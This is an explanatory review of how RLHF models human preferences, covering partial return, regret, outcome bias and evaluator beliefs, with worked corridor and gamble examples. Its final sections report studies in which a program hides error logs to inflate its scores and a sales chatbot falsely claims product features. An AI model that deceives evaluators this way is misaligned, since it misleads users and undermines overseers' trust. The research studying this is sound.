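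| Segment | Start value | Partial return | End value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | 7 | −2 | 9 | 0 |
| B → A → A | 8 | −2 | 7 | 3 |
| B → C → goal | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The first two segments have the same partial return, so the partial return model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. Their regrets differ by 3, so the regret model gives the first about a 95% chance. Most people would presumably choose the first.

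Every step in the third segment is correct, as in the first, so the regret model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred to the other. The partial return model gives the third a chance of more than 99.9%. An evaluator might well prefer the third, in which the learner arrives, so the regret model is not always the more intuitive of the two.

Knox and colleagues also considered a compromise that adds the end value to partial return but leaves out the start value. It can fail to separate good clips from bad ones when they start in different places. A step right from A and a step left from C both lose a point and end at B, so the compromise scores them equally, although one is correct and the other has a regret of 2.

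Partial return does worst in tasks where the reward stays the same until the end. In chess, if only the result earns reward, every clip that stops before the end of the game has a partial return of zero. The model then predicts that people are equally likely to prefer a clip of a blunder or a clip of a winning move.

The two models can favour opposite segments, as in an example from Knox and colleagues. In the first clip, a fast car drives towards a brick wall without hitting anything, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Suppose a scrape has a reward of −5, a crash −100 and everything else 0. The partial return is then 0 for the first clip and −5 for the second, so the partial return model gives the first a 99% chance of being preferred. The regret model favours the second. The first clip has a regret of 100 because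 the car could have avoided any loss at the start but could no longer avoid the crash by the end. The second has a regret of −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0 because a scrape was already the best possible result when the clip began.

This disagreement depends on where the clip stops. If it ran for another second, partial return would include the crash too. The two models give identical probabilities if transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task, because the end values are zero and the start values cancel. For instance, walking straight from A to the goal returns 7, and bumping into the wall first returns 6. The difference is 1 by either measure, so the straight walk has a 73% chance of being preferred under both models.

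*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates preferences between complete trajectories and labels them by summed reward, on the grounds that summed reward is a poor guide to how people judge shorter segments. But a preference between complete trajectories gives less information about which steps were good than a preference between shorter segments does.

### What unlimited preferences would reveal

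Knox and colleagues also ask how much a learner could find out from evaluators who followed each preference model perfectly. They imagine a hidden reward function that generates infinitely many preference labels for every possible pair of segments of some fixed length. The learner then looks for a reward function and a discount factor that fit these labels as well as possible. The preference model is identifiable if, for any task and segment length, every best fit has the same optimal policies as the hidden reward function and its discount factor, even if the rewards differ.

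Their proof that regret is identifiable has four steps:

1. With unlimited labels, a best-fitting reward function gives every pair of segments the same preference probability as the hidden one.
2. The segment with less regret always has more than a 50% chance, so both reward functions rank all segments in the same order.
3. Regret can't fall below zero, and it equals zero only when every step is optimal. The top rank therefore contains all the optimal segments and no others.
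4. An action is optimal in a state exactly when some optimal segment includes it there. Since both functions put the same segments in the top rank, they have the same optimal actions and so the same optimal policies.

The proof uses only the order of the segments. It works whether evaluators sometimes choose the worse segment or never do.

Partial return has no fixed maximum that identifies optimal behaviour. The top-ranked segments are those with the most reward, and the best policy may never pass through them.

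The clearest failure comes from adding a constant to every reward. Suppose each step in the corridor earned +1 instead of −1, with the same 10 extra points for reaching the goal. Every two-step segment that stays in the corridor gains 4 points, so the difference between any two of them is unchanged. Evaluators who judged by partial return would prefer each segment as often as before. But the learner now gains a point with every step, so without discounting it does best by never reaching the goal.

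A constant c added to every reward works like the generous evaluator's bonus in Knox and Stone's maze. It can change which policy is best, but only if the learner's behaviour affects when the task ends. Comparison labels don't determine c, so the fitted reward function may contain any value of it, even if the evaluator isn't generous.

Regret does change with the constant. With γ at 0.99, wandering forever in the altered corridor is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 points, while finishing from C is worth 11. Finishing therefore has a regret of 100 − 11 = 89 under the new rewards, up from 0 under the old ones. Evaluators who judged by regret would start to reject finishing, so the change in rewards would show in their choices.

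Christiano and colleagues knew that comparisons don't determine the reward's additive constant, and they normalized the fitted rewards to average zero. They also removed every episode ending that depended on the learner's behaviour because, they said, such endings give away information about the task. A robot that fell over incurred a penalty instead of ending the task, and successive Atari games counted as one continuous episode. Knox and colleagues suspect that the common practice of fixing a task's length is also partly a response to this weakness of partial return.

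The constant does affect the comparison when some segments end the task early. If one segment ends after a single step and the other continues for three, the constant adds c to the first sum and 3c to the second, so it no longer cancels. Knox and colleagues added pairs like this to their dataset to give partial return a better chance of performing well.

But such pairs may need many labels. In the corridor, finishing from C beats stepping left and back by 11 points under the old rewards and by 9 under the new ones. Evaluators would choose it more than 99.9% of the time in both cases, so it would take tens of thousands of labels to tell the two reward functions apart.

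Partial return can also fail because evaluators are too reliable. In a simplified version of another example from Knox and colleagues, a learner can leave a building through a door, for a reward of −3, or by a side route of two steps, each with a reward of −1. The side route is better, but the door would be better if each side step had a reward of −2. An evaluator who compares single steps by partial return without error would choose a side step over the door in both cases, since −1 and −2 are both higher than −3. The learner therefore cannot tell from these choices which route is better.

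Under the logistic formula, evaluators who judge by partial return would choose the side-route step 88% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second, so a learner could tell the cases apart by how often evaluators make mistakes. A learner that assumes partial return therefore depends on people making mistakes at the right rate, which Knox and colleagues consider undesirable. Evaluators who judged by regret would choose the side route in the first case and the door in the second. Knox and colleagues also find that partial return fails with gambles and, when segments are one step long, fails to recover the discount factor.

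Recent work, including *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), still cites this advantage of regret. Identifiability is a reason to want people to judge by regret, but it isn't evidence that they do. The proof also assumes unlimited labels and a learner that can represent any reward function.

### Does the evaluator know what is best?

The regret model rests on three assumptions about people, all acknowledged by Knox and colleagues. One is that choices follow the logistic formula, so mistakes become very rare when one segment is much better. Real evaluators sometimes misread a clip even when the answer is obvious, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of choices were random. The partial return model has the same problem. The identifiability proof still holds, because a fixed share of random choices doesn't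 change which segment is more likely to be chosen.

Another assumption is that people prefer a good decision to a lucky result, which may not be true. If evaluators judge results instead, the change in expected return is an alternative measure, since it includes the effects of luck.

The regret model's most doubtful assumption is that evaluators can recognise optimal behaviour. To report regret exactly, a person would have to know the reward for every step, how the world responds to every action and the best plan from every state. That is easy in the corridor, but hardly anyone could do it for a robot with dozens of moving parts. *SP3O* makes this objection.

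One reply is that an evaluator only has to notice which segment is further from the best behaviour, and gross mistakes are often easy to see. Knox and colleagues designed the task for their human experiment so that bad behaviour was easy to spot but the best route was hard to work out. Many methods that learn from demonstrations similarly assume that the demonstrator acts almost optimally.

The alternative in *SP3O* adds the partial return to a forecast of the reward the learner will go on to receive if it continues with the policy in the clip. This requires less of evaluators, who can base the forecast on the clip and don't have to know a better policy. The forecast may be wrong, but discounting reduces the effect of the error in a longer segment. Longer segments also mean fewer comparisons in the same viewing time, so an intermediate length is best. The experiments used simulated preferences,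 so they don't establish that people make such forecasts.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the regret formula but replacing the optimal advantage with the advantage under the policy the evaluator expects the learner to have after training. This is close to the advantage reading of live feedback, except that the evaluator considers the learner's expected future policy rather than its current one.

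The table applies all four models to the first two corridor segments. For the last two models, it assumes an evaluator who expects the learner to keep moving at random, which makes the state values −2 at A, 0 at B and 4 at C. A higher score is better.

| Score | A → B → C | B → A → A | Chance of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| Negated regret | 0 | −3 | 95% |
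| Partial return plus forecast | 2 | −4 | 99.8% |
| Advantage under the expected policy | 4 | −4 | 99.97% |

The three models that account for what happens after a segment all favour the same segment, so a choice like this can be evidence against partial return but gives little evidence of which future a person has in mind. The three can disagree when a route suits only a skilled learner, such as the narrow bridge that a clumsy learner falls off. In an example from Dandekar and colleagues, an evaluator who assumes perfect driving chooses a short road along a cliff. A car that learns from this choice but drives imperfectly could go over the edge.

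One simulation suggests that evaluators shouldn't always assume the best. In it, a program supplied preferences for a learner in a small grid with two cliff cells, and some of the learner's moves were random.

| Share of random moves | Average return if the evaluator assumes none | Average return if the evaluator knows the share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

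Knowing the learner's limits helped when it was clumsy, but at 10% the assumption of perfect behaviour gave better results.

Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether such beliefs affect people's choices. One group watched a video of a car driving well, and another watched a car drift across lanes and crash. Both groups then chose between faster and more cautious driving. The group that saw the crash favoured cautious driving more than the other (46 people in each group, p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed reliably from a third that saw no video. Seeing a crash might also make people more cautious regardless of what they think of the car, although the group that saw it did comment more negatively on the car's skills. People who judged every learner against optimal behaviour would have no reason to choose differently after seeing the video.

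People may also mix the two standards. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, measure the gap between the best possible result and the result the learner would get by continuing in its own way. They argue that someone who reads half of a solution imagines both how it will continue and what the writer could have done instead. They report better training results with this measure, which supports the method but is only indirect evidence of how people judge.

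Partial return is a simple sum, but regret depends on V*, which the learning algorithm, like the evaluator, has to estimate. V* changes whenever the algorithm adjusts its reward function, and recalculating the best policy each time would be slow. For their experiment, a small delivery game, Knox and colleagues prepared about 70 policies in advance and recorded how much of each kind of reward each policy would collect. They could then calculate each policy's value under a new reward function and use the highest value as an estimate of V*. The game had only six kinds of reward, and they expect choosing suitable policies to be harder in a complex task.

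## How well each preference model predicts human choices

To test a preference model on people, researchers must know what rewards those people have in mind, because partial return and regret both depend on them. So in their 2022 study, Knox and colleagues invented a small delivery game and taught people its rewards as sums of money. They could then calculate the partial return and regret of any clip and check which better predicted people's choices.

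### The delivery game

A van moves one cell at a time on a 10-by-10 grid. A move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Some cells contain a roadblock, which costs another $1, or a coin worth $1. Coins stay in place after the van collects them, but a coin at best cancels the cost of the move, so the van can't make money by going in circles. The game ends when the van reaches the destination, which earns $50, or hits a sheep, which loses $50.

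Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. They read that the aim was to maximise the van's financial result, then drove it through practice maps that each taught one or two rules, and twice on the map used in the experiment. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long, and answered "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

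The researchers also excluded 93 of the 143 participants. Of these, 58 scored too low on a quiz about the rules, and 35 preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't, which the researchers took as a sign of confusion or inattention. The remaining 50 people supplied 1,812 preferences. Both models predict a strong preference against hitting a sheep, so this filter probably didn't favour either, but the results cover only the third of participants who understood the game and paid attention.

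### Regret predicts better, by a little

The researchers measured each model by its cross-entropy loss on people's choices. They first fitted a scale factor on nine tenths of the data, because people may respond more or less strongly to a dollar than the logistic formula assumes. They then tested the model on the other tenth, and did this ten times.

| Model | Test loss | Accuracy that would give this loss |
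|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 69% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 74% |
| Three fitted weights | 0.548 | 76% |

The last column converts each loss into the accuracy of a hypothetical forecaster with the same loss, who is equally confident about every pair and is right exactly as often as that confidence implies. It is not a count of the model's correct predictions.

The difference of about 0.05 between partial return and regret is small for any single choice but adds up over many. After 20 typical choices, the regret model would have assigned the actual answers about 2.6 times the probability that the partial return model did, and after 100 choices about 110 times. Choices by the same person aren't independent, so the real evidence is weaker than these ratios imply, but 1,812 choices are still enough to favour regret clearly.

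A second test doesn't depend on the logistic formula. The researchers took pairs of clips whose partial returns differed by a fixed amount and checked whether the change in state value from the start to the end of each clip still affected people's choices. It would have no effect if people judged by partial return alone. For differences of $1 and $2, the only ones with enough informative pairs, the change in state value had a rank correlation with choice of at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001). So people considered where the van started or ended up as well as the partial return.

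### How much each part of regret counts

Regret gives equal weight to the start value, the partial return and the end value. To see whether people do the same, Knox and colleagues fitted a separate weight to each:

score = −0.18 × start value + 0.34 × partial return + 0.32 × end value

People gave the end value almost as much weight as the partial return, but gave the start value only about half as much. These weights are closer to regret than to partial return, which gives the start and end values no weight. They are about halfway between regret and the compromise model that ignores the start value. Since the weights come from pooled choices, they could describe 50 people who each give the start value about half weight, or a mix of people who weigh it fully and people who ignore it.

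In the corridor, the fitted weights give the walk from B to the goal a 58% chance of being preferred to the walk from A to C. That seems more plausible than the regret model's 50% or the partial return model's near certainty.

The weights also suggest that people respond less reliably to small differences than the unscaled formula predicts. With these weights, if two clips differ only by $2 in partial return, the better one has a 66% chance of being chosen, compared with 88% under the unscaled formula.

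Much of people's behaviour remains unexplained even with three weights. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because every "same" answer adds at least 0.69 to the loss of a model that can only predict left or right. The researchers also tried adding a fixed chance of a random answer, which Christiano and colleagues had set at 10%, and found no improvement. But they had already excluded everyone who ever preferred hitting a sheep, which probably removed many of the careless answers this addition is meant to explain.

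### Learning the rewards from people's choices

The researchers next hid the true rewards and tried to recover them from the choices. They fitted a reward function under each preference model, calculated the best policy for it, and scored that policy using the true rewards. A score of 0 matches random driving, and 1 is optimal. They counted scores above 0.9 as near-optimal.

The 1,812 preferences were divided into sets of equal size to test how many labels each model needed. With about 18 to 91 labels per set, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the other model. With about 181 or more, both models always did, although the regret model's average score was still slightly higher.

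The partial return model did this well only when the training data included clips that ended early. The first batch of 1,437 preferences included many pairs on which the two models disagreed, but none in which one clip ended the game sooner than the other. Trained on this batch alone, the partial return model produced a policy that scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while the regret model scored 0.999. The researchers then collected a second batch, designed to improve the partial return model's results, which included clips that ended early. When they removed only the pairs with early endings from the full dataset, the scores were again −12.7 and 0.999.

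The collapse comes mostly from a constant that comparisons can't determine under partial return unless they include early endings. A partial return learner would have this problem even if people judged exactly as it assumes.

Part of the regret model's advantage with small training sets may also be unrelated to how people choose. In simulations on 100 random maps, a program labelled clips according to each model, and each model was then trained on its own labels. With 30 labels, the regret model reached near-optimal driving on 83 maps and the partial return model on 73. A model can therefore learn faster even when no human choices are involved, so the test losses are better evidence about people than the driving scores.

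The regret model's advantage was also uneven when the researchers tested the learned rewards on 100 new maps. With about 91 or 362 human labels, the partial return model fell short of near-optimal driving roughly twice as often as the regret model. The two did about equally well with about 18 or 181 labels, and with half or all of the data.

### What the delivery game can't settle

Teaching people the rewards made the test possible but may also have influenced the result. Participants had learned that the van's overall finances mattered and had driven to the destination themselves, so they had good reason to think about what would happen after a clip ended. Christiano and colleagues had asked people to judge only what they saw, and that instruction might have brought choices more in line with partial return. Later experiments have tried to shift people's choices in this way.

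The money was also imaginary, since every participant received $5 regardless of their choices. Participants didn't have to work out what they wanted the van to do, whereas in most applications evaluators bring their own goals, which may be vague or change as they watch.

The size of the gap between the models depends partly on which clips people saw. The researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which partial return and regret favour different clips. This makes the models easier to tell apart, but the gap could be smaller in a dataset where the two models usually agree.

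Moves in the game also involved no chance, so the 2022 results can't separate regret from the change in expected return, or show whether people judge the quality of a decision or its outcome. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, and treat regret and the change in expected return as separate models that the 2022 results support equally.

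However, the game does test one of regret's weak points, because its best routes were hard to work out. Regret still predicted people's choices better than partial return did, which suggests that a rough sense of the better route is enough. But the study covers only one map and very short clips, and knowing roughly where a van should go is much easier than knowing how a robot should move its joints.

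### Rewards that depend on what came before

Another possibility is that people do add up rewards, but give some moments more weight than others and judge each moment in light of earlier ones. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, built a model on this idea. It scores a segment of n steps as

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each reward r can depend on everything in the segment up to that step, and each weight w can depend on the whole segment. If every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the current step, the model is equivalent to partial return. The model uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to learn the rewards and weights from preferences.

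Kim and colleagues tested it on simulated robots, using three-second clips. They provided the human labels themselves, following written instructions, and also had a program label clips by summed task reward. They then trained policies on the learned rewards. The table gives average scores. In the first two groups of tasks, a score of 100 represents expert performance, while the robot arm's scores are success rates.

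| Task | Source of labels | Summed reward | History, equal weights | History, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot in a maze | People | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Ant robot in a maze | Program | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Hopping and walking | People | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Hopping and walking | Program | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Robot arm | People | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |
| Robot arm | Program | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |

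In the maze, learned weights more than doubled the score when the labels came from people, but they also nearly doubled it when the labels followed summed reward exactly. The improvement therefore doesn't prove that people weight moments unequally. Kim and colleagues think the model may learn a more useful reward by using the history.

The hopping and walking tasks are more informative because learned weights made a large difference with human labels and almost none with the program's labels. But most of that difference comes from one of the four datasets, in which a one-legged robot scored 84.5 with the new model and 11.6 with summed reward. The summed-reward scores for that robot also varied widely between training runs.

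People and the program often disagreed about which clip was better. In one example, the program scored a clip higher because the ant robot was closer to the goal, but the person rejected it because the robot had flipped over. This is evidence that people don't judge by the task's summed reward, but a model doesn't need a memory of earlier steps to explain it. A regret model could also predict the rejection, because a robot on its back has poor prospects. Evaluators also had written instructions to mark down an ant that had fallen or was heading away from the goal, even if it was closer, so their choices may reflect the instructions more than their natural way of judging.

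The double backflip is stronger evidence for including history in the model. Whether a robot should start another rotation depends on how many it has already completed, and its current position doesn't reveal that. After 300 human comparisons, a hopping robot learned the double backflip with the history-dependent model but failed with a reward based only on the current step. This shows that some goals can't be captured without information about earlier steps, even if evaluators judged by regret.

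Kim and colleagues compared the resulting policies but didn't measure how well each model predicted unseen choices. They also didn't test regret, though they suggest combining it with their own model. Their results therefore can't be compared with the losses from the delivery game.

### Forecasting from the behaviour in the clip

The forecasting model in *SP3O* falls between partial return and regret. For a segment of L steps,

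score = discounted rewards before the last step + γᴸ⁻¹ × Q̂(last state, last action)

Q̂ is the evaluator's estimate of the return from the last action onwards under the learner's current policy. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an error in this estimate shrinks to 96% of its size in a five-step segment and to 61% in a 50-step segment.

The experiments used computer-generated preferences, with no human participants. For the robot tasks, a program calculated each segment's score from the true rewards, using the reward the learner later received as the forecast. It then simulated 50 answers for each pair of segments. For a language task, an automatic toxicity detector chose between sentences.

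The delivery game offers some indirect evidence about people. The compromise model that ignores the start value is similar in form to the *SP3O* model. When Knox and colleagues learned rewards from human choices, the regret model matched or beat this compromise model at every dataset size. The fitted weights are less decisive, since people gave the start value about half the weight that regret requires, and the *SP3O* model gives it none.

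However, neither result fairly tests forecasting from a learner's current behaviour. The first batch of clips came from a list of every possible three-move path, so people had no learner's habits to observe. A better test would show people longer clips from learners of different ability and check whether they judged identical endings differently.

### Recent work in robotics and control

Researchers still use both the partial return and regret models. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) calls them the two mainstream choices and sets out a learning method for each. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) uses an advantage-based model to train robot arms, citing earlier work by Knox and colleagues as evidence that summed reward doesn't match human preferences.

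Applying regret to whole trajectories can require a further assumption. Vatsa and colleagues assume that if a person prefers one trajectory, each of its steps is probably better than the corresponding step in the other. Regret doesn't imply this, because a robot that makes one serious mistake can still have less total regret than a robot that makes many small ones. The assumption would then rate the serious mistake as probably better than the other robot's corresponding step. Evidence that people compare segments by regret therefore doesn't justify inferring from their choice which segment is better at every step.

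## Judging the outcome or judging the decision

When chance plays no part, as in the delivery game, the best decision always produces the best available outcome. But on an icy road, a careful driver can skid while a reckless one gets home safely. An evaluator could base feedback on the outcome, or on whether the choice was wise given what the driver could have known.

### A gamble with two prizes

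Knox and colleagues use a one-step gamble to show what a learner misses when evaluators respond only to results. The learner can take a safe action, which gives a reward of 0, or a risky one, which gives 11 or −10 with equal chance. The risky action is better because its average reward is ½ × 11 − ½ × 10 = 0.5.

An evaluator who judges outcomes without error prefers a win from the risky action to the safe action, and the safe action to a loss. An evaluator who judges decisions by regret prefers the risky action to the safe one whether it wins or loses, and is indifferent between the win and the loss because the learner made the same good choice both times.

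Now suppose the prize is 9 instead of 11. The risky action loses 0.5 on average, so the safe action is now the best choice. The evaluator who judges decisions now prefers the safe action to both gambles. The evaluator who judges outcomes gives the same answers as before, since 9 and 11 are both more than 0. A learner can't tell from these answers whether to gamble, however many it collects.

Such answers reveal only an ordinal utility, which ranks outcomes from best to worst. To decide whether to take a risk, the learner needs a cardinal utility, which also shows how far apart the outcomes are. Here it has to know whether a win is further above the safe payment than a loss is below it. Preferences between lotteries (sets of possible outcomes with known probabilities) can supply this information. Regret also supplies it, because an evaluator who judges the risky action by regret judges the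 whole lottery rather than the one result that came up.

As with the door and the side route, evaluators' mistakes could in principle supply the missing information. Under the logistic formula, an evaluator who judges outcomes would choose the safe action over a win about 17 times in a million when the prize is 11, and 123 times in a million when it is 9. A learner would need tens of thousands of comparisons to tell the two prizes apart. An evaluator who judges by regret would choose the gamble over the safe action 62% of the time when the prize is 11 and 38% of the time when it is 9, so a few dozen comparisons would usually be enough.

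Longer segments can also solve this problem. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, point out that a long course of behaviour can serve the same purpose as a lottery. If the learner could repeat the gamble, a segment with one win and one loss would total +1 with a prize of 11 and −1 with a prize of 9. Someone comparing that segment with two safe actions would choose differently depending on the prize, even if they judged only by results.

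### Change in expected return

Partial return is not the only way to judge an outcome. An evaluator may also consider how much better or worse the learner's prospects have become. The change in expected return does this:

change in expected return = partial return + V*(end state) − V*(start state)

Without chance, this is regret with its sign reversed. With chance, the two differ by the learner's luck:

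change in expected return = −regret + luck

The luck in a single step is r + V*(s′) − Q*(s, a), which is how much better the step turned out than the same action does on average. In the gamble, the value of the start state is 0.5 when the prize is 11 and 0 when the prize is 9.

| Prize | What happened | Negated regret | Luck | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Safe action | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
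| 11 | Win | 0 | +10.5 | +10.5 |
| 11 | Loss | 0 | −10.5 | −10.5 |
| 9 | Safe action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | Win | −0.5 | +9.5 | +9 |
| 9 | Loss | −0.5 | −9.5 | −10 |

In the last column, the win ranks first and the loss last for both prizes, so the change in expected return has the same weakness here as partial return.

The two measures can still disagree. If one in ten steps right from the patch of ice at B in the corridor slides the learner back to A, the optimal values become about 6.8 at A and 7.8 at B, and stay at 9 at C. A clean step and a slip have the same partial return, −1, and the same regret, 0. But the clean step changes the expected return by −1 + 9 − 7.8 = +0.2, and the slip changes it by −1 + 6.8 − 7.8 = −2. Only an evaluator who judges by change in expected return would favour the clean step, choosing it about 90% of the time.

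Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested people in a version of the delivery game that involves chance, mainly to see whether the wording of a question can steer them towards one of these measures. More evidence on how people treat luck comes from psychology.

### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is letting a result affect one's rating of a decision when the result is no evidence of the decision's quality. A result can be fair evidence if the decision maker may have known more than the person rating the decision. A bad accident, for example, is a reason to suspect carelessness. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave people the odds and told them that the decision maker had no further information.

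In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that relieves pain and adds five years of life, but kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the patient died. Across all the matched cases, a good result added 0.70 points. Seven of the eight students asked afterwards said that results should not count, but those seven also gave higher ratings when the result was good.

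People may doubt that a medical story includes everything the physician knew, so another experiment used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. Forty people rated his decision on a scale from −30 to +30, giving it an average of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he got nothing. They also rated decisions to avoid a gamble about 5 points higher when the gamble would have lost than when it would have won.

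These participants saw both versions of each case, which might have suggested that the result was supposed to matter. In the last experiment, each of 111 students saw only one kind of result. Each imagined that another student was choosing decks of cards for both of them. After two wins, 18 students became more willing to let that person keep choosing and one became less willing. After two losses, five became more willing and 20 became less willing. The rest did not change their minds.

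Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case online with 692 people, each of whom saw one version. When the physician had made the decision, participants rated it 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made it, the difference was 0.77. The original study found smaller differences, 0.53 and 0.21, possibly because its participants remembered and repeated their earlier ratings. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other replication. The effect therefore seems reliable in this case, but its size in other cases is less certain.

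Unlike the students, the people in the replication generally thought results should count. Their average answer was above 4 on a five-point scale when asked if they ought to take the outcome into account. Only 44 people answered below the midpoint, and they showed the bias too, with a difference of 0.64 standard deviations. Participants answered after learning the result, which may have influenced them. Even so, many evaluators may think it is right to judge by results, and reminding them to be fair wouldn't change that.

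The decision itself still affected ratings. In the replication, ratings of the heart operation stayed above zero even when the operation failed. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a physician decided whether to order a cancer test, and the patient turned out to have cancer or not. The patient's condition changed the average rating by 6 to 8 points, while the choice about the test changed it by 18 to 20. But people wrongly preferred ordering the test. Even a positive result would have raised the chance of cancer only from 5% to about 17%, and the physician and patient had agreed to treat only if it reached 20%, so the test could not have affected the treatment.

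Results may affect how people judge a decision partly through hindsight bias, the tendency to think that whatever happened was likely all along. Telling people the odds should limit this bias. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch report in *Looking back on the London Olympics* that outcome and hindsight affect evaluations independently, so correcting one would not necessarily correct the other.

For a learner, the evidence suggests a score somewhere between regret and change in expected return:

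score = −regret + w × luck

A weight w of 0 gives regret, and a weight of 1 gives change in expected return. These experiments concern ratings of other people's decisions, so they don't show what w would be for someone training a machine. But even a small w can hide which action is better when the stakes are large. In the gamble, an evaluator with a w of only 0.06 ranks the win above the safe action and the safe action above the loss for both prizes, so a learner given only those rankings again can't tell whether to gamble.

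### The evaluator's beliefs

Judging a decision requires knowing the odds, and evaluators may have them wrong. Suppose someone believes that the gamble with a prize of 11 wins only 40% of the time. To this person, the gamble appears to lose 1.6 points on average, so they prefer the safe action. A learner that uses the true odds, and is designed on the assumption that the evaluator does too, will treat this false belief as a difference in goals and infer that the prize is worth less than 10 to the evaluator.

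To prevent this, Marklund and Van Roy give the evaluator's expectations a separate place in the preference model. They assume that people score a segment by its bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = partial return + V(end state)

V has no asterisk here because it is the evaluator's own forecast of what will follow, which may be wrong. In one example, a robot has to reach a treasure, and every step costs a point. One segment shows one step to the left, away from the treasure, and the other shows two steps towards it. Someone who believes that a robot leaving the left edge reappears on the right will prefer the first segment. Suppose a learner has a correct model of the grid, which doesn't wrap around. If it is designed to interpret preferences as judgments of regret, it will infer that the evaluator wants the robot at the left edge. If it is designed to interpret them as judgments of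 bootstrapped return, it can attribute the preference for the left edge to V, then discard V and plan with the rewards alone.

The learner can separate rewards from the forecast because rewards count at every step of a segment, while the forecast counts only at its end. If two segments end in the same state, the forecasts cancel and the choice depends only on rewards. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under certain assumptions, unlimited choices of this kind reveal the evaluator's goals even if the forecast is wrong.

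They also simulated two evaluators who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 25-cell grid but disagreed about whether the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered the same rewards from both. The simulated evaluators followed the model exactly, but the learner still needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce its typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards. That is eight times as many as people supplied in the delivery game. Pairs that ended in the same state made learning faster.

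*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a later paper, uses the same choice model with V* as the forecast. With either forecast, the model counts luck, as an outcome judge would, and scores the win at 11, the safe action at 0 and the loss at −10. It also leaves out the start value, which people in the delivery game took into account. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for it.

### When the evaluator can't see everything

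A forecast can also go wrong because the learner controls what the evaluator sees. In one example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a program installs software and the evaluator sees only its log. The program can hide its error messages, so the evaluator has to guess how likely an empty log is to conceal an error.

Suppose a success scores 10 points and a failure −10, and the evaluator thinks that 20% of empty logs come from failed installations. The evaluator then scores an empty log at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. A failure with a visible error message scores −10, so the program gains 16 points by hiding the message. A more suspicious evaluator reduces this gain but doesn't remove it unless they treat every empty log as a failure. They also give a lower score to an installation that succeeded without any messages.

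Judging the outcome doesn't help here because the evaluator doesn't see the real outcome. Judging the decision would help if the evaluator could see the command that hid the errors, because choosing to hide errors is suspicious whether or not anything went wrong.

### Showing the consequences first

Advice creates a similar problem, because its value depends on what the user does with it. A person who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of a conversation has to predict whether the purchase will be satisfactory, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) calls this a foresight judgment and argues that training on it rewards false optimism. Its remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the evaluator a simulated consequence before collecting the judgment.

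In their main task, a chatbot knew the prices and features of three products, and the user had to ask about them. For example, the user might need a television with 8K resolution. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable one scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option.

A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, simulated the consequences and chose the better of two conversations. The researchers used 10,000 of these choices to train smaller chatbots. For one chatbot and training method, training on immediate judgments led to an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true score of −0.71. The chatbot claimed that products had features they lacked. Training on hindsight judgments instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the true score to 0.18.

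The simulated consequences don't have to be perfectly accurate. The simulator has no access to what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot can't improve its score by making the simulator more optimistic. The true score was still +0.12 when the small chatbot's own model, a less accurate simulator, simulated the consequences.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs, and buyers could return the product.

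| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on hindsight judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

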